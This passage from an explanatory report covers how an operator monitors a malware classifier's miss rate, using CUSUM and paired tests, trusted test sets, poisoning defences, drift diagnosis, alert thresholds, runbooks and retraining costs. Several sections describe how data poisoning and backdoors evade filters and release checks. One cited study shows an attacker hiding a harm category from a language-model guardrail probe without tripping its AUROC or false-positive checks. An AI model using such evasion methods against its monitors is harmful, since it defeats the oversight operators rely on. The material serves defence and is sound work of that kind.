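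The calculation assumes that the operator knows the baseline exactly. If the operator estimated the 5% from 20 weeks of data, error in the baseline delays the signal from week 11 to week 13. The delay is longer if the operator started adding up misses a full normal year before the rise. The total then takes 18 weeks to pass its limit, which is no better than the single-week chart. A CUSUM avoids most of this delay because its total keeps returning to zero while the rate is normal.

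Like any method based on live misses, this one fails if false labels hide them.

### Testing each new version on the same files

A trusted test set is a protected collection of verified cases on which the operator tests every new model version. Both versions classify the same files, so the operator can compare them file by file. Suppose the set contains 2,000 malicious files:

| | New version catches | New version misses | Total |
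|---|---|---|---|
| Old version catches | 1,885 | 15 | 1,900 |
| Old version misses | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Total | 1,890 | 110 | 2,000 |

The FNR has risen from 5% to 5.5%. McNemar's test, the standard method for paired results like these, uses only the 20 files on which the versions disagree. If the versions were equally good, each of those files would be as likely to go one way as the other:

z = (15 − 5) / √(15 + 5) = 2.24

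The exact chance of 15 or more of the 20 going against the new version is 2%. If the operator treated the two results as independent samples, z would be only about 0.7, and a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in four. The formula for independent samples includes differences in how hard the files are to catch as noise, even though both versions were tested on the same files. The operator would need about 20,000 files for each version to get a z of 2.24 without pairing.

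The advantage shrinks if the versions disagree often. With 60 newly missed files and 50 newly caught ones, the totals would still be 100 and 110, but z would be 0.95. Retraining can change many decisions even without poisoning. An operator can measure this by retraining on the same data with a different random seed and counting how many decisions change.

### How a trusted test set can fail

A trusted test set becomes outdated, just as inserted test files do. The operator should regularly add recent verified files and run the archived classifier versions on them too, so that old and new versions are still tested on the same files.

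A test set can also leak, either into the training data or to an attacker, who can then check that the poison doesn't change how the classifier labels those files. OWASP's software-security guide *Development-time threats* recommends storing training and test data in separate areas with restricted access, and checking each entry against its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, to detect any later change.

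A few false entries can badly distort a classifier's threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied small classifiers that read a language model's internal state and flag harmful prompts. After the language model changes, an operator can reset the classifier's threshold so that it flags 1% of a stored set of harmless prompts. In a set of 1,000, that threshold depends on the ten or so highest scores. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of the set with high-scoring harmful prompts, the threshold rose so far that the classifier flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

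The set may contain no files from the attacked slice. A family that makes up one in 2,000 malicious files has a 37% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 2,000. Operators can include more files from rare but dangerous families, then weight the results if they also want to estimate the overall FNR.

### What to check before release

A company that compares each candidate only with its predecessor on the test set can miss a slow decline. Suppose every new version misses three files that the previous one caught and catches one that it missed. Each comparison gives a z of 2 / √4 = 1, which is unremarkable. If the changes affect different files each time, the fifth new version misses 15 files that the original caught and catches five that it missed, so z is 2.24. A release check should therefore compare the candidate with the original, to show the full size of the decline, and with the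 last several versions, to help date it.

The original version will eventually be a poor standard for new kinds of malware because its training data didn't include them. It remains useful for the malware it could catch, and if a new version misses those files, the misses need an explanation.

The check also has to use the same decision threshold as the live scanner. AUROC, a common alternative, measures how well a classifier ranks positives above negatives and ignores the threshold. In the ordinary model updates that Shire and Kim tested, the largest change took the false-positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%, but AUROC never moved by more than 0.0058 in their main comparisons. A check based on AUROC flagged only 1.9% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved. The false-negative rate can also rise without changing AUROC. If every score falls by the same amount,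 the ranking stays the same but more malicious files drop below the threshold.

High-harm slices need their own checks. Suppose the test set contains 200 ransomware files, and the new version misses six that the old one caught and catches no new ones. If new misses and new catches were equally likely, the chance that all six changes would be misses is 1.6%. But if the other 1,800 files include ten newly missed and ten newly caught, the test on the whole set gives a z of only 1.2. Each separate check adds a chance of a false alarm, so they should be limited to the slices where a miss would do the most damage.

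Shire and Kim also tested an attacker who controlled the model update and tried to hide one category of harm. For one of the three categories they targeted, detection fell in three out of five attempts without triggering the AUROC check or a check on the false-positive rate. A test on labelled harmful prompts from each category flagged all three successful attempts. Shire and Kim added this test after seeing the attack's results, so it still needs confirmation on new attacks. The attacker had far more control than someone who can only add files to a training set.

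*Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) applies a similar comparison during training instead of before release. The method stores examples of the released model's safe behaviour, predicts how each update will affect them, and penalises only updates likely to weaken that behaviour. For the scanner, the stored examples could be malicious files that the original version caught. How well this works depends on which examples the operator stores.

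### Testing data before accepting it

A release check finds damage after training, but an operator can also test new data before adding it to the training set. An early method was reject on negative impact (RONI), which Nelson and colleagues proposed in 2008 for spam filters. As *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) explains, the defender trains one model on trusted data and another on the same data plus one new example. If the example makes the model too much worse, the defender rejects it.

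RONI worked well against emails stuffed with a whole dictionary of words, because even one such email visibly damaged the filter. It failed against emails designed to block one particular future message, since their effect might not show on the test emails.

Later assessments found this weakness in other settings. *Manipulating Machine Learning* (2018) tested models that predict numbers, such as house prices, and reported that RONI finds only examples with a large individual effect. In one case, RONI left the error 18% higher than no defence did.

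*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (2018) tested RONI on an Android malware classifier that poisoning had caused to miss specific malicious apps. RONI often ran out of time, and in the 97 successful attacks where it finished, it found none of the poisoned examples. A targeted version, which measures the effect on the app that the attacker wants to protect, reversed 15% of the attacks. But *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) points out that the defender would have to know which cases the attacker wants missed. Computation is another obstacle, since the researchers would have had to train more than 50,000 models for a neural network that classified images.

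Slow poisoning is especially hard for RONI to find. If 100 poisoned files together raise the scanner's misses on the test set from 100 to 110, each file adds a tenth of a miss on average, so adding any one of them will usually have no measurable effect. *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions* (2022) also warns that poisoned data may not affect test-set performance at all. This happens with a backdoor if no test file contains its trigger.

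### Grouping data by source

Testing poisoned files together makes their combined effect easier to see. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposes grouping training data by provenance, meaning its recorded origin, such as a device or user account. The method trains the model with and without each group and removes the group if the model does better without it on a trusted set. This also takes far less computing than RONI because there are fewer sources than files.

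In one simulation, two of 12 devices sent poisoned data, which cut accuracy by about 20%. The method needed at least 120 trusted examples to do better than no defence, and it came close to perfect detection with 280. An improved version of RONI did poorly even with larger trusted sets.

The method depends on most sources being uncompromised. In tests with 100 examples per device, it stopped helping once half the devices were compromised, although it still helped at that level with fewer examples per device. With 50 examples per device and 10% of devices compromised, it lowered accuracy from 85.8% to 83.4%. One likely reason is that it removes a source after even a small measured improvement, so it can discard uncompromised data by chance. The scanner's operator could require a statistically significant paired result before removing a source.

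Baracaldo and colleagues tested attacks on overall accuracy in which compromised devices sent only poisoned data. A more careful attacker could mix a little poisoned data into useful data and target one malware family. To detect this, the operator would have to compare misses for each important family with and without each source's data.

When operators have no trusted set, Baracaldo and colleagues recommend removing a suspect source's data from both the training and evaluation data. In a small example, removing the poison only from the training data lowered measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the poison left in the evaluation data favored the poisoned model. Removing it from both raised measured accuracy to 93%.

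Capping each source's share of the training data limits the damage even if no test detects the poison. Suppose the scanner's company trains on 100,000 files and accepts no more than 1% from any source. An attacker would then need at least four sources to add 4,000 poisoned files, but could easily create them if they can open accounts freely. The cap therefore has to apply to something harder to create in bulk, such as verified customers, and the company can count a public upload site as a single source. That would also restrict how many files it can use from a site where it may first see new malware.

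Provenance records show where a file came from, which helps the company remove everything from a source that turns out to be compromised, but they can't confirm that the file is safe or that its label is right.

### How well do newer filters work?

Many defences search the training data for examples that look unusual. *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for training data that combines images and text, removed an average of 98.4% of the poison across 19 poisoned datasets while discarding 5.4% of the clean data.

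Even removing 98.4% of the poison may leave enough to do harm. If an attacker adds 4,000 files, 64 remain. In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026), a study of voice-command recognition, a few dozen poisoned examples sharply raised the attack's success rate, while overall accuracy stayed at about 94.7%. The study's filter removed more than 98% of the poison in most tests, so whether it stopped an attack could depend on how many poisoned examples the attacker added.

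Results on malware detectors are worse. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) tested six defences against data poisoning. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 92% of the time on average, and most combinations of detector and defence left the success rate close to that. Most of these defences look for data that stands out, but the poisoned data resembled normal training files. This study is the closest to the scanner's situation, so the high removal rates from other fields are a poor guide to what the scanner's company should expect.

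Filters also have trouble with rare but legitimate data. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) found that methods for improving a model's performance on under-represented groups struggle to tell legitimate examples from poison. Files from new malware families are unusual too, and if the 5.4% of clean data that a filter discards includes most of them, the filter itself will raise the FNR.

Some defences compare new data with verified clean examples. *SAGE* (2026) describes one whose accuracy fell from roughly 0.9 to 0.7 as the verified share of the data shrank from 20% towards 0.5%. It identifies the purity of the verified set as a bigger difficulty than its size. Standard filters assume that only a small fraction of the data is poisoned. Repeated retraining can break this assumption, because an attacker who controls little of the total data may still control most of one new batch. *Addressing The Devastating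 Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* describes these filters as unsuited to models that learn in stages and identifies a significant gap in defences for such models.

### Is it poisoning or drift?

After an alert, investigators need to know whether the malware changed or the training damaged the model, because the answer affects the remedy. Retraining on recent files is a common response to natural drift in malware, and *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares ways to schedule it. But if the recent files include poisoned samples, retraining on them makes the problem worse.

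A drift alarm is not enough to establish that data has been poisoned. *Online AutoML* (2026) ran a drift detector on poisoned data from networks of connected devices. Few of the alarms coincided with poisoning, and they showed no clear overlap with poisoning by false labels. Poisoning can also occur without a drift alarm. *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Yudin, Reddy and colleagues, 2024) explains that poisoned examples can keep their original classification, so a monitor that tracks errors may not register them.

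A better test is to run old models on new cases and new models on old cases. *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) describes the first half, which is to train a model on early files from a malware family, leave it unchanged, and test it on later batches. Any fall in accuracy must then come from changes in the files.

Suppose that the scanner's current version misses too many of this month's files. Investigators run an older version on the same files and the current version on verified files from before the rise:

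| Old version on new files | New version on old files | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More misses | Normal | The malware has changed, through drift or evasion |
| Normal | More misses | Training damaged the model, through poisoning, wrong labels or a mistake |
| More misses | More misses | Both have happened |
| Normal | Normal | The new version fails only on something in the new files, such as a backdoor trigger or a poisoned new family, or the rise was chance |

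The pattern in the second row can also have an innocent cause. If the company replaced old training files with recent ones, the new version may have lost its ability to catch malware that no longer circulates. For the last row, investigators should compare the two versions file by file on the new cases. A group of similar files that only the old version catches points to a fault in the recent training. None of these tests will find a backdoor that nobody has used yet.

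If the tests point to training, investigators should next retrain the model without the suspect data. Suppose the current version misses 110 of the 2,000 test files and a version trained without one suspect source misses 101. Removing any data can change the result, so investigators should also remove the same number of files at random, several times. If the versions with random removals miss between 107 and 112 files, the suspect source is probably responsible. The company can run this test only if it has kept its old models, training data and settings.

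Even a clear result doesn't prove an attack, because files mislabeled by accident can do the same damage. Evidence of intent has to come from elsewhere, such as many accounts that opened on the same day and uploaded files with the same odd feature.

To check for a suspected backdoor, Yudin and colleagues propose adding increasing amounts of random noise to an individual file's features and measuring how much the model's malware score changes. Noise can break a trigger and reverse the model's decision, so they expect the score to change most for files with a trigger, less for unfamiliar files, and least for ordinary files. Preliminary tests on network traffic and Android apps showed strong differences between poisoned and drifted files. The test needs the right amount of noise, because too little leaves the trigger working and too much disturbs every file's score.

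## How should the threshold be chosen, and what should an alert set off?

Raising the alert threshold reduces false alarms but lets more malicious files through before anyone reacts. To choose a threshold, the operator has to estimate how much harm false alarms and late alerts each cause.

### Comparing the costs

Expected yearly cost = false alarms × cost of an investigation + real rises × extra misses before detection × harm of a miss

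Suppose an investigation costs $5,000. Once a year the scanner's FNR rises from 5% to 6%, which adds ten misses a week until an alert leads engineers to the fault. The table compares the ten percent rule, the three-standard-deviation rule and two limits between them:

| Misses that set off the alert | False alarms a year | Extra misses before detection | Yearly cost, $100 a miss | Yearly cost, $2,000 a miss |
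|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 (ten percent rule) | 11 | 14 | $56,000 | $82,000 |
| 61 | 3.5 | 21 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| 67 | 0.6 | 52 | $8,000 | $107,000 |
| 71 (three standard deviations) | 0.1 | 119 | $13,000 | $239,000 |

If a miss does $100 of harm on average, the ten percent rule costs over four times as much as the three-standard-deviation rule. At $2,000 a miss, it costs about a third as much. The two rules cost the same at about $510 a miss. Neither rule minimizes cost at $100 or $2,000 a miss, where the cheapest limits are 67 and 61, respectively.

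The result also depends on how often the rate rises and how far. If a rise to 6% happens only once in five years, the ten percent rule is worth its false alarms only when a miss costs more than about $2,600. If the FNR doubles whenever something goes wrong, both rules almost always catch it in the first week, so the ten percent rule adds false alarms for almost no benefit.

The harm of a miss is usually the hardest figure to estimate. Most missed files may do little damage while one piece of ransomware closes a hospital, so a single average can mislead. The operator can compare limits using both a low and a high estimate of harm, and can assess dangerous slices separately. If the same limit does well in every case, the operator doesn't need a more exact figure.

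### Alert fatigue

The formula assumes that somebody investigates every alert properly. Under the ten percent rule, about eleven of the twelve investigations in the example would find nothing. People who keep finding nothing tend to stop looking carefully, a problem called alert fatigue.

Suppose the team dismisses three in four alerts without looking. It then investigates about 2.7 false alarms a year, and if the false-negative rate rises to 6%, about 55 extra files get through before anybody investigates. If the team instead raised the limit to 62 misses and investigated every alert, it would investigate the same number of false alarms, but only about 24 extra files would get through. A team that can't investigate every alert should therefore raise the limit, because the alerts it dismisses at random include some of the strongest ones.

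Alerts also differ in urgency. MLflow recommends paging someone immediately for a sudden collapse in an important model, and leaving slow seasonal drift in a minor input for a weekly review. It also describes a practice from Google's reliability engineers, who set an error budget for a period and send an alert when errors are on course to exhaust it before the next review.

The scanner normally has 650 misses a quarter, and the company could allow 65 more. An FNR of 5.5% would use up that allowance in 13 weeks, an FNR of 6% in six and a half weeks, and double the normal rate in nine days. A rise to 5.5% can wait for the quarterly review, but someone needs to respond to a doubling the same day. The calculation should use enough data to distinguish a real rise from one bad week.

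### A procedure for setting the limit

An operator can set the limit in six steps:

1. **State the smallest rise that matters.** The scanner's company might decide that ten more missed files a week justify an investigation, which means a rise to 6%.
2. **Check the label volume.** The sample-size formula for a single test gives about 3,100 positives for a rise from 5% to 6%, or just over three weeks of labels. If the company wanted to catch a rise to 5.5% within four weeks, it would need about 3,000 labelled positives a week, three times as many as it has. It would have to buy more labels, wait longer or accept a larger rise.
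3. **Set a budget for false alarms.** This depends on how many fruitless investigations the team can do properly. Suppose the answer is about one a year.
4. **Derive the limit.** A weekly limit of 65 misses gives a false alarm about every 48 weeks and catches a rise to 6% after 3.7 weeks on average. A CUSUM set up for that rise, with a limit of about 3.9, gives one about every 52 weeks and takes three weeks. The CUSUM is slightly faster, though some teams will prefer the simpler rule.
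5. **Replay the limit on past data.** The cases have to stay in their original order, and the data should not be the same data that supplied the baseline. If the calculated rate is right, a normal year brings four or more false alarms only about 2% of the time. A replay with that many suggests that the misses vary more than the formula assumes, or that the scanner really did decline during the year.
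6. **Simulate declines.** Changing one in every 95 recorded catches to a miss raises the FNR from 5% to 6%. The operator can start such a decline at many different points in the records and measure the delay.

Real faults often affect one kind of file, so a simulation with randomly chosen misses is too easy in that respect. The operator should also simulate a scanner that stops detecting a whole malware family, and one whose detection rate falls slightly each week. All these simulations start from finished labels, so they don't test whether reviewers would find the misses. The operator can test this by including some known malicious files in an ordinary audit with the scanner's verdict hidden.

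### Relative thresholds and absolute ceilings

A relative threshold is suited to detecting whether the classifier has changed, while an absolute ceiling, such as an FNR of 7%, is suited to judging whether the harm is still acceptable. ValidMind's *Set thresholds and alerts*, a guide to software for managing model risk, gives an example of fixed levels in which a customer model has a Gini score of 0.75. The Gini score measures how well the model ranks cases. Because 0.75 is below the low-risk limit of 0.8 but above the medium-risk limit of 0.6, the model's owners, developers and validators get an email.

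A relative threshold and a fixed ceiling can each catch increases that the other misses. In the earlier example, poisoning in steps of 9% never reached the relative threshold, but it would have crossed a fixed ceiling of 7% at the fourth retraining. But if engineers improved the scanner to an FNR of 4%, the FNR could then rise by 75% without an alert if the ceiling were the only limit.

Most operators therefore need both limits, with an alert when either is exceeded. A very accurate classifier may also need a minimum rise, below which no alert is sent. At a baseline false-negative rate of 1%, a relative rise of 10% adds one miss per 1,000 positives, which may not justify an investigation. If the classifier guards against catastrophic events, one additional miss may matter a great deal, and the minimum should be lower or absent.

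### Warning first, acting later

The operator can use two alert levels to ease the trade-off between fast detection and false alarms. A low first limit triggers extra labelling, and only the new labels can trigger a costly response. SAS, a statistical software company, gives example settings for a related scheme, in which a small fall in one performance measure triggers a warning email and larger falls trigger an alert.

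Suppose the scanner's 1,000 labelled files come from a sample of customers. After any week with 56 or more misses, the operator labels another 3,000 malicious files from other customers in that week's traffic. The company acts only if the scanner missed at least 170 of them, or 5.7%.

| Scheme | False call to act | Average delay for a rise to 6% | Extra positives labelled in a normal year |
|---|---|---|---|
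| One weekly limit of 67 in 1,000 | Every 94 weeks | 5.2 weeks | None |
| Two levels | Every 89 weeks | 1.8 weeks | 33,000 |
| 4,000 labels every week, limit of 233 | Every 96 weeks | 1.5 weeks | 156,000 |

The two-level scheme detects a rise almost as fast as labelling four times as many files every week, and it needs about a fifth of the extra labelling. This advantage depends on getting the extra labels quickly. If the operator has to wait for the next two weeks' malware instead, the scheme does no better than a single weekly limit with a similar false alarm rate.

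The second decision should use only the new labels. When the scanner hasn't changed, weeks that set off the warning average about 60 misses, because only weeks with unusually many misses by chance set it off. Adding those misses to the second sample would count the same chance excess twice.

### Where does ten percent come from?

There appears to be no published derivation of a ten percent trigger for the FNR, so the figure is best treated as a convention. Several software tools use ten percent as a default for other purposes. Deepchecks' *TrainTestPerformance*, a documentation page for a model-testing library, describes a check that fails by default if performance on test data is more than ten percent worse than on training data. ValidMind has a test with the same default limit. Both compare two datasets, and neither default is specific to missed positives.

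Other tools use different thresholds. Evidently AI's *All tests*, which documents an older version of a monitoring library, gives a default of 20% above or below the reference for recall and 10% for several measures of error in numerical predictions. Pega's *Prediction Studio notification types*, which documents a business-software product, lists an alert for a 20% fall in performance since the previous day.

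These defaults would give the scanner very different protection. With Evidently AI's limit, recall could fall from 95% to 76%, and the FNR rise from 5% to 24%, before the test failed. Pega's alert would never go off for a measure that fell by 19% every day, even though the measure would lose almost half its value in three days.

IBM measures drift in percentage points of accuracy, so a fall from 90% to 80% counts as 10% drift. It lets the model's owner set the tolerance because the right amount varies by use. The scanner could miss every malicious file and still be 99.8% accurate, so a tolerance of ten points would never trigger an alert.

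Two recent security guides discuss alerts but don't give a threshold for the FNR. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) recommends both single-signal and combined alerts. Its single-signal example fires when the profanity rate exceeds 1%. Its combined example requires both a 20% drop in a model's confidence and a threefold increase in inputs unlike the training data.

The numbers are examples of the format and have no stated derivation. A 1% limit has the same problem with small samples as the ten percent rule, since one profane answer among 50 gives a rate of 2%. Requiring two signals reduces false alarms but also catches fewer real declines. If each signal independently catches 70% of declines, both fire for only 49%. If the scanner confidently labels malware "harmless" and the malware looks like ordinary files, neither part of OWASP's combined alert would go off.

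The other guide is the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group. It recommends that organisations set clear thresholds and calibrate baselines to avoid false positives. Both guides focus on language models and similar systems, but this advice applies equally to a malware scanner.

In September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) invited comments on how to measure the performance of medical AI in actual use, including on triggers for reassessment, according to a law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. FDA's *Request For Public Comment* is explicitly for discussion and is neither draft nor final guidance, so a company can't cite it as authority for a particular threshold.

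### What to do when the alert fires

OWASP advises linking every alert to a runbook, written instructions listing who is on call and what to do in the first hour. The Coalition for Secure AI adds that investigators should copy the evidence before changing anything. For the scanner, that means saving the current model, its settings, the week's files and their labels, and stopping any scheduled retraining.

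Investigators should check the labels and the data pipeline first, because these checks are quick and a fault there can make every later comparison misleading. Reviewers should re-examine the new misses without seeing the first verdict. Engineers should check whether labels arrived faster than usual, whether anyone changed the labelling method, and whether any input field is empty or in the wrong unit.

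Next, investigators break the misses down by slice. If 12 of 15 extra misses are archives, the problem probably lies in one file format or one malware family. If the extra misses are spread evenly across slices, a change in the decision threshold or in the whole model is more likely. When investigators single out a slice because it looks bad, they need to confirm the problem on new files.

Then they run the current and previous versions of the model on the same files, old and new, to separate changes in the malware from damage in training. The response depends on what they find:

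| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Labels or input data were wrong | Repair the fault and recalculate the affected weeks |
| Both versions miss a new kind of malware | Send similar files to human reviewers, then retrain on verified samples |
| The new version misses files that the old one catches | Roll back and quarantine the training data added since |
| No cause found | Keep the baseline and continue the extra labelling |

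Extra human review gives a team more time to respond but can be expensive. In the earlier audit example, 20,000 passed files with scores near the decision threshold contained 40 of the 50 weekly misses, so reviewers would have to read 500 files for each miss they caught. Lowering the decision threshold to flag all 20,000 automatically would be cheaper for the company but would block 19,960 harmless files.

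A rollback restores the old model's weaknesses, so the operator should first check that the old model does better than the current one on this week's malware. A rollback also leaves the training data unchanged, so if poisoned files remain there, the next retraining will bring the fault back.

If the rise is serious, the company should act before completing this whole sequence. If misses have doubled, for example, it should increase human review as soon as the first checks confirm the labels, and look for the cause afterwards. Someone must already have the authority to do this. In the Coalition for Secure AI's sample plan, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, engineers carry it out, and the legal team advises.

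### When to retrain

Some systems respond to a rise in misses by retraining automatically on recent data, which can increase the share of poisoned files in the training set. Suppose 1,000 of the scanner's 100,000 training files are poisoned, and all 1,000 arrived in the last month. Retraining on only the latest 20,000 files would raise the poisoned share from 1% to 5%. Recent data also has the least reliable labels, because many of the latest misses are still recorded as harmless.

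An attacker could plant poisoned files, then immediately send disguised malware to set off the alert and get the company to retrain on those files. After an alert, someone should therefore check where the new data came from before deciding whether to retrain. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends retraining from trusted baselines and validating the new model before it returns to full use. OWASP counts a change in behaviour after retraining as a possible sign of poisoning and suggests that dashboards flag unscheduled retraining.

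Even with clean data, retraining costs money, and the improvement may not be worth it. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, write the cost of a retraining schedule, in units of one period's predictions, as:

Cost = α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in every period

α = cost of one retraining / (cost of one error × predictions per period)

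The error rate in each period is that of the most recently trained model. For the scanner, which sees 1,000 positives a week, the error rate can be the FNR. If retraining costs $50,000 and a miss costs $2,000, α is 50,000 / (2,000 × 1,000) = 0.025. Retraining that lowers the FNR from 6% to 5% saves 0.01 a week in the same units, so it pays for itself in two and a half weeks. If a miss costs $100, α is 0.5 and the same retraining takes 50 weeks, by which time the new model may be out of date too.

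The operator doesn't know the future error rates, so the method forecasts them from the records of earlier models. It retrains only if retraining lowers a cautious estimate of the total cost, taken from the high end of the forecast. Regol and colleagues found that this consistently did better than existing methods on five real and two synthetic datasets. Methods that retrain whenever they detect drift worked well when retraining was cheap, but retrained far too often when it was expensive.

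The operator still has to supply α. Cash App's *When to Retrain a Machine Learning Model*, a summary from the payments company where several of the researchers work, says a rough estimate and some records of past performance are enough. The experiments measured accuracy, so an operator who cares mainly about misses would need to test the method on the FNR. Forecasts from past models may also fail when an attacker changes tactics.

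The formula can include the risk of poisoning in the cost of retraining. Suppose there is a 5% chance that unchecked new data would double the scanner's FNR for four weeks. The 200 extra misses would cause $400,000 of harm at $2,000 each, so the expected cost is $20,000, which raises the cost of each retraining from $50,000 to $70,000. Checking the new data's sources and testing the new model are worth doing every time if they cost less than $20,000 and remove most of that risk.
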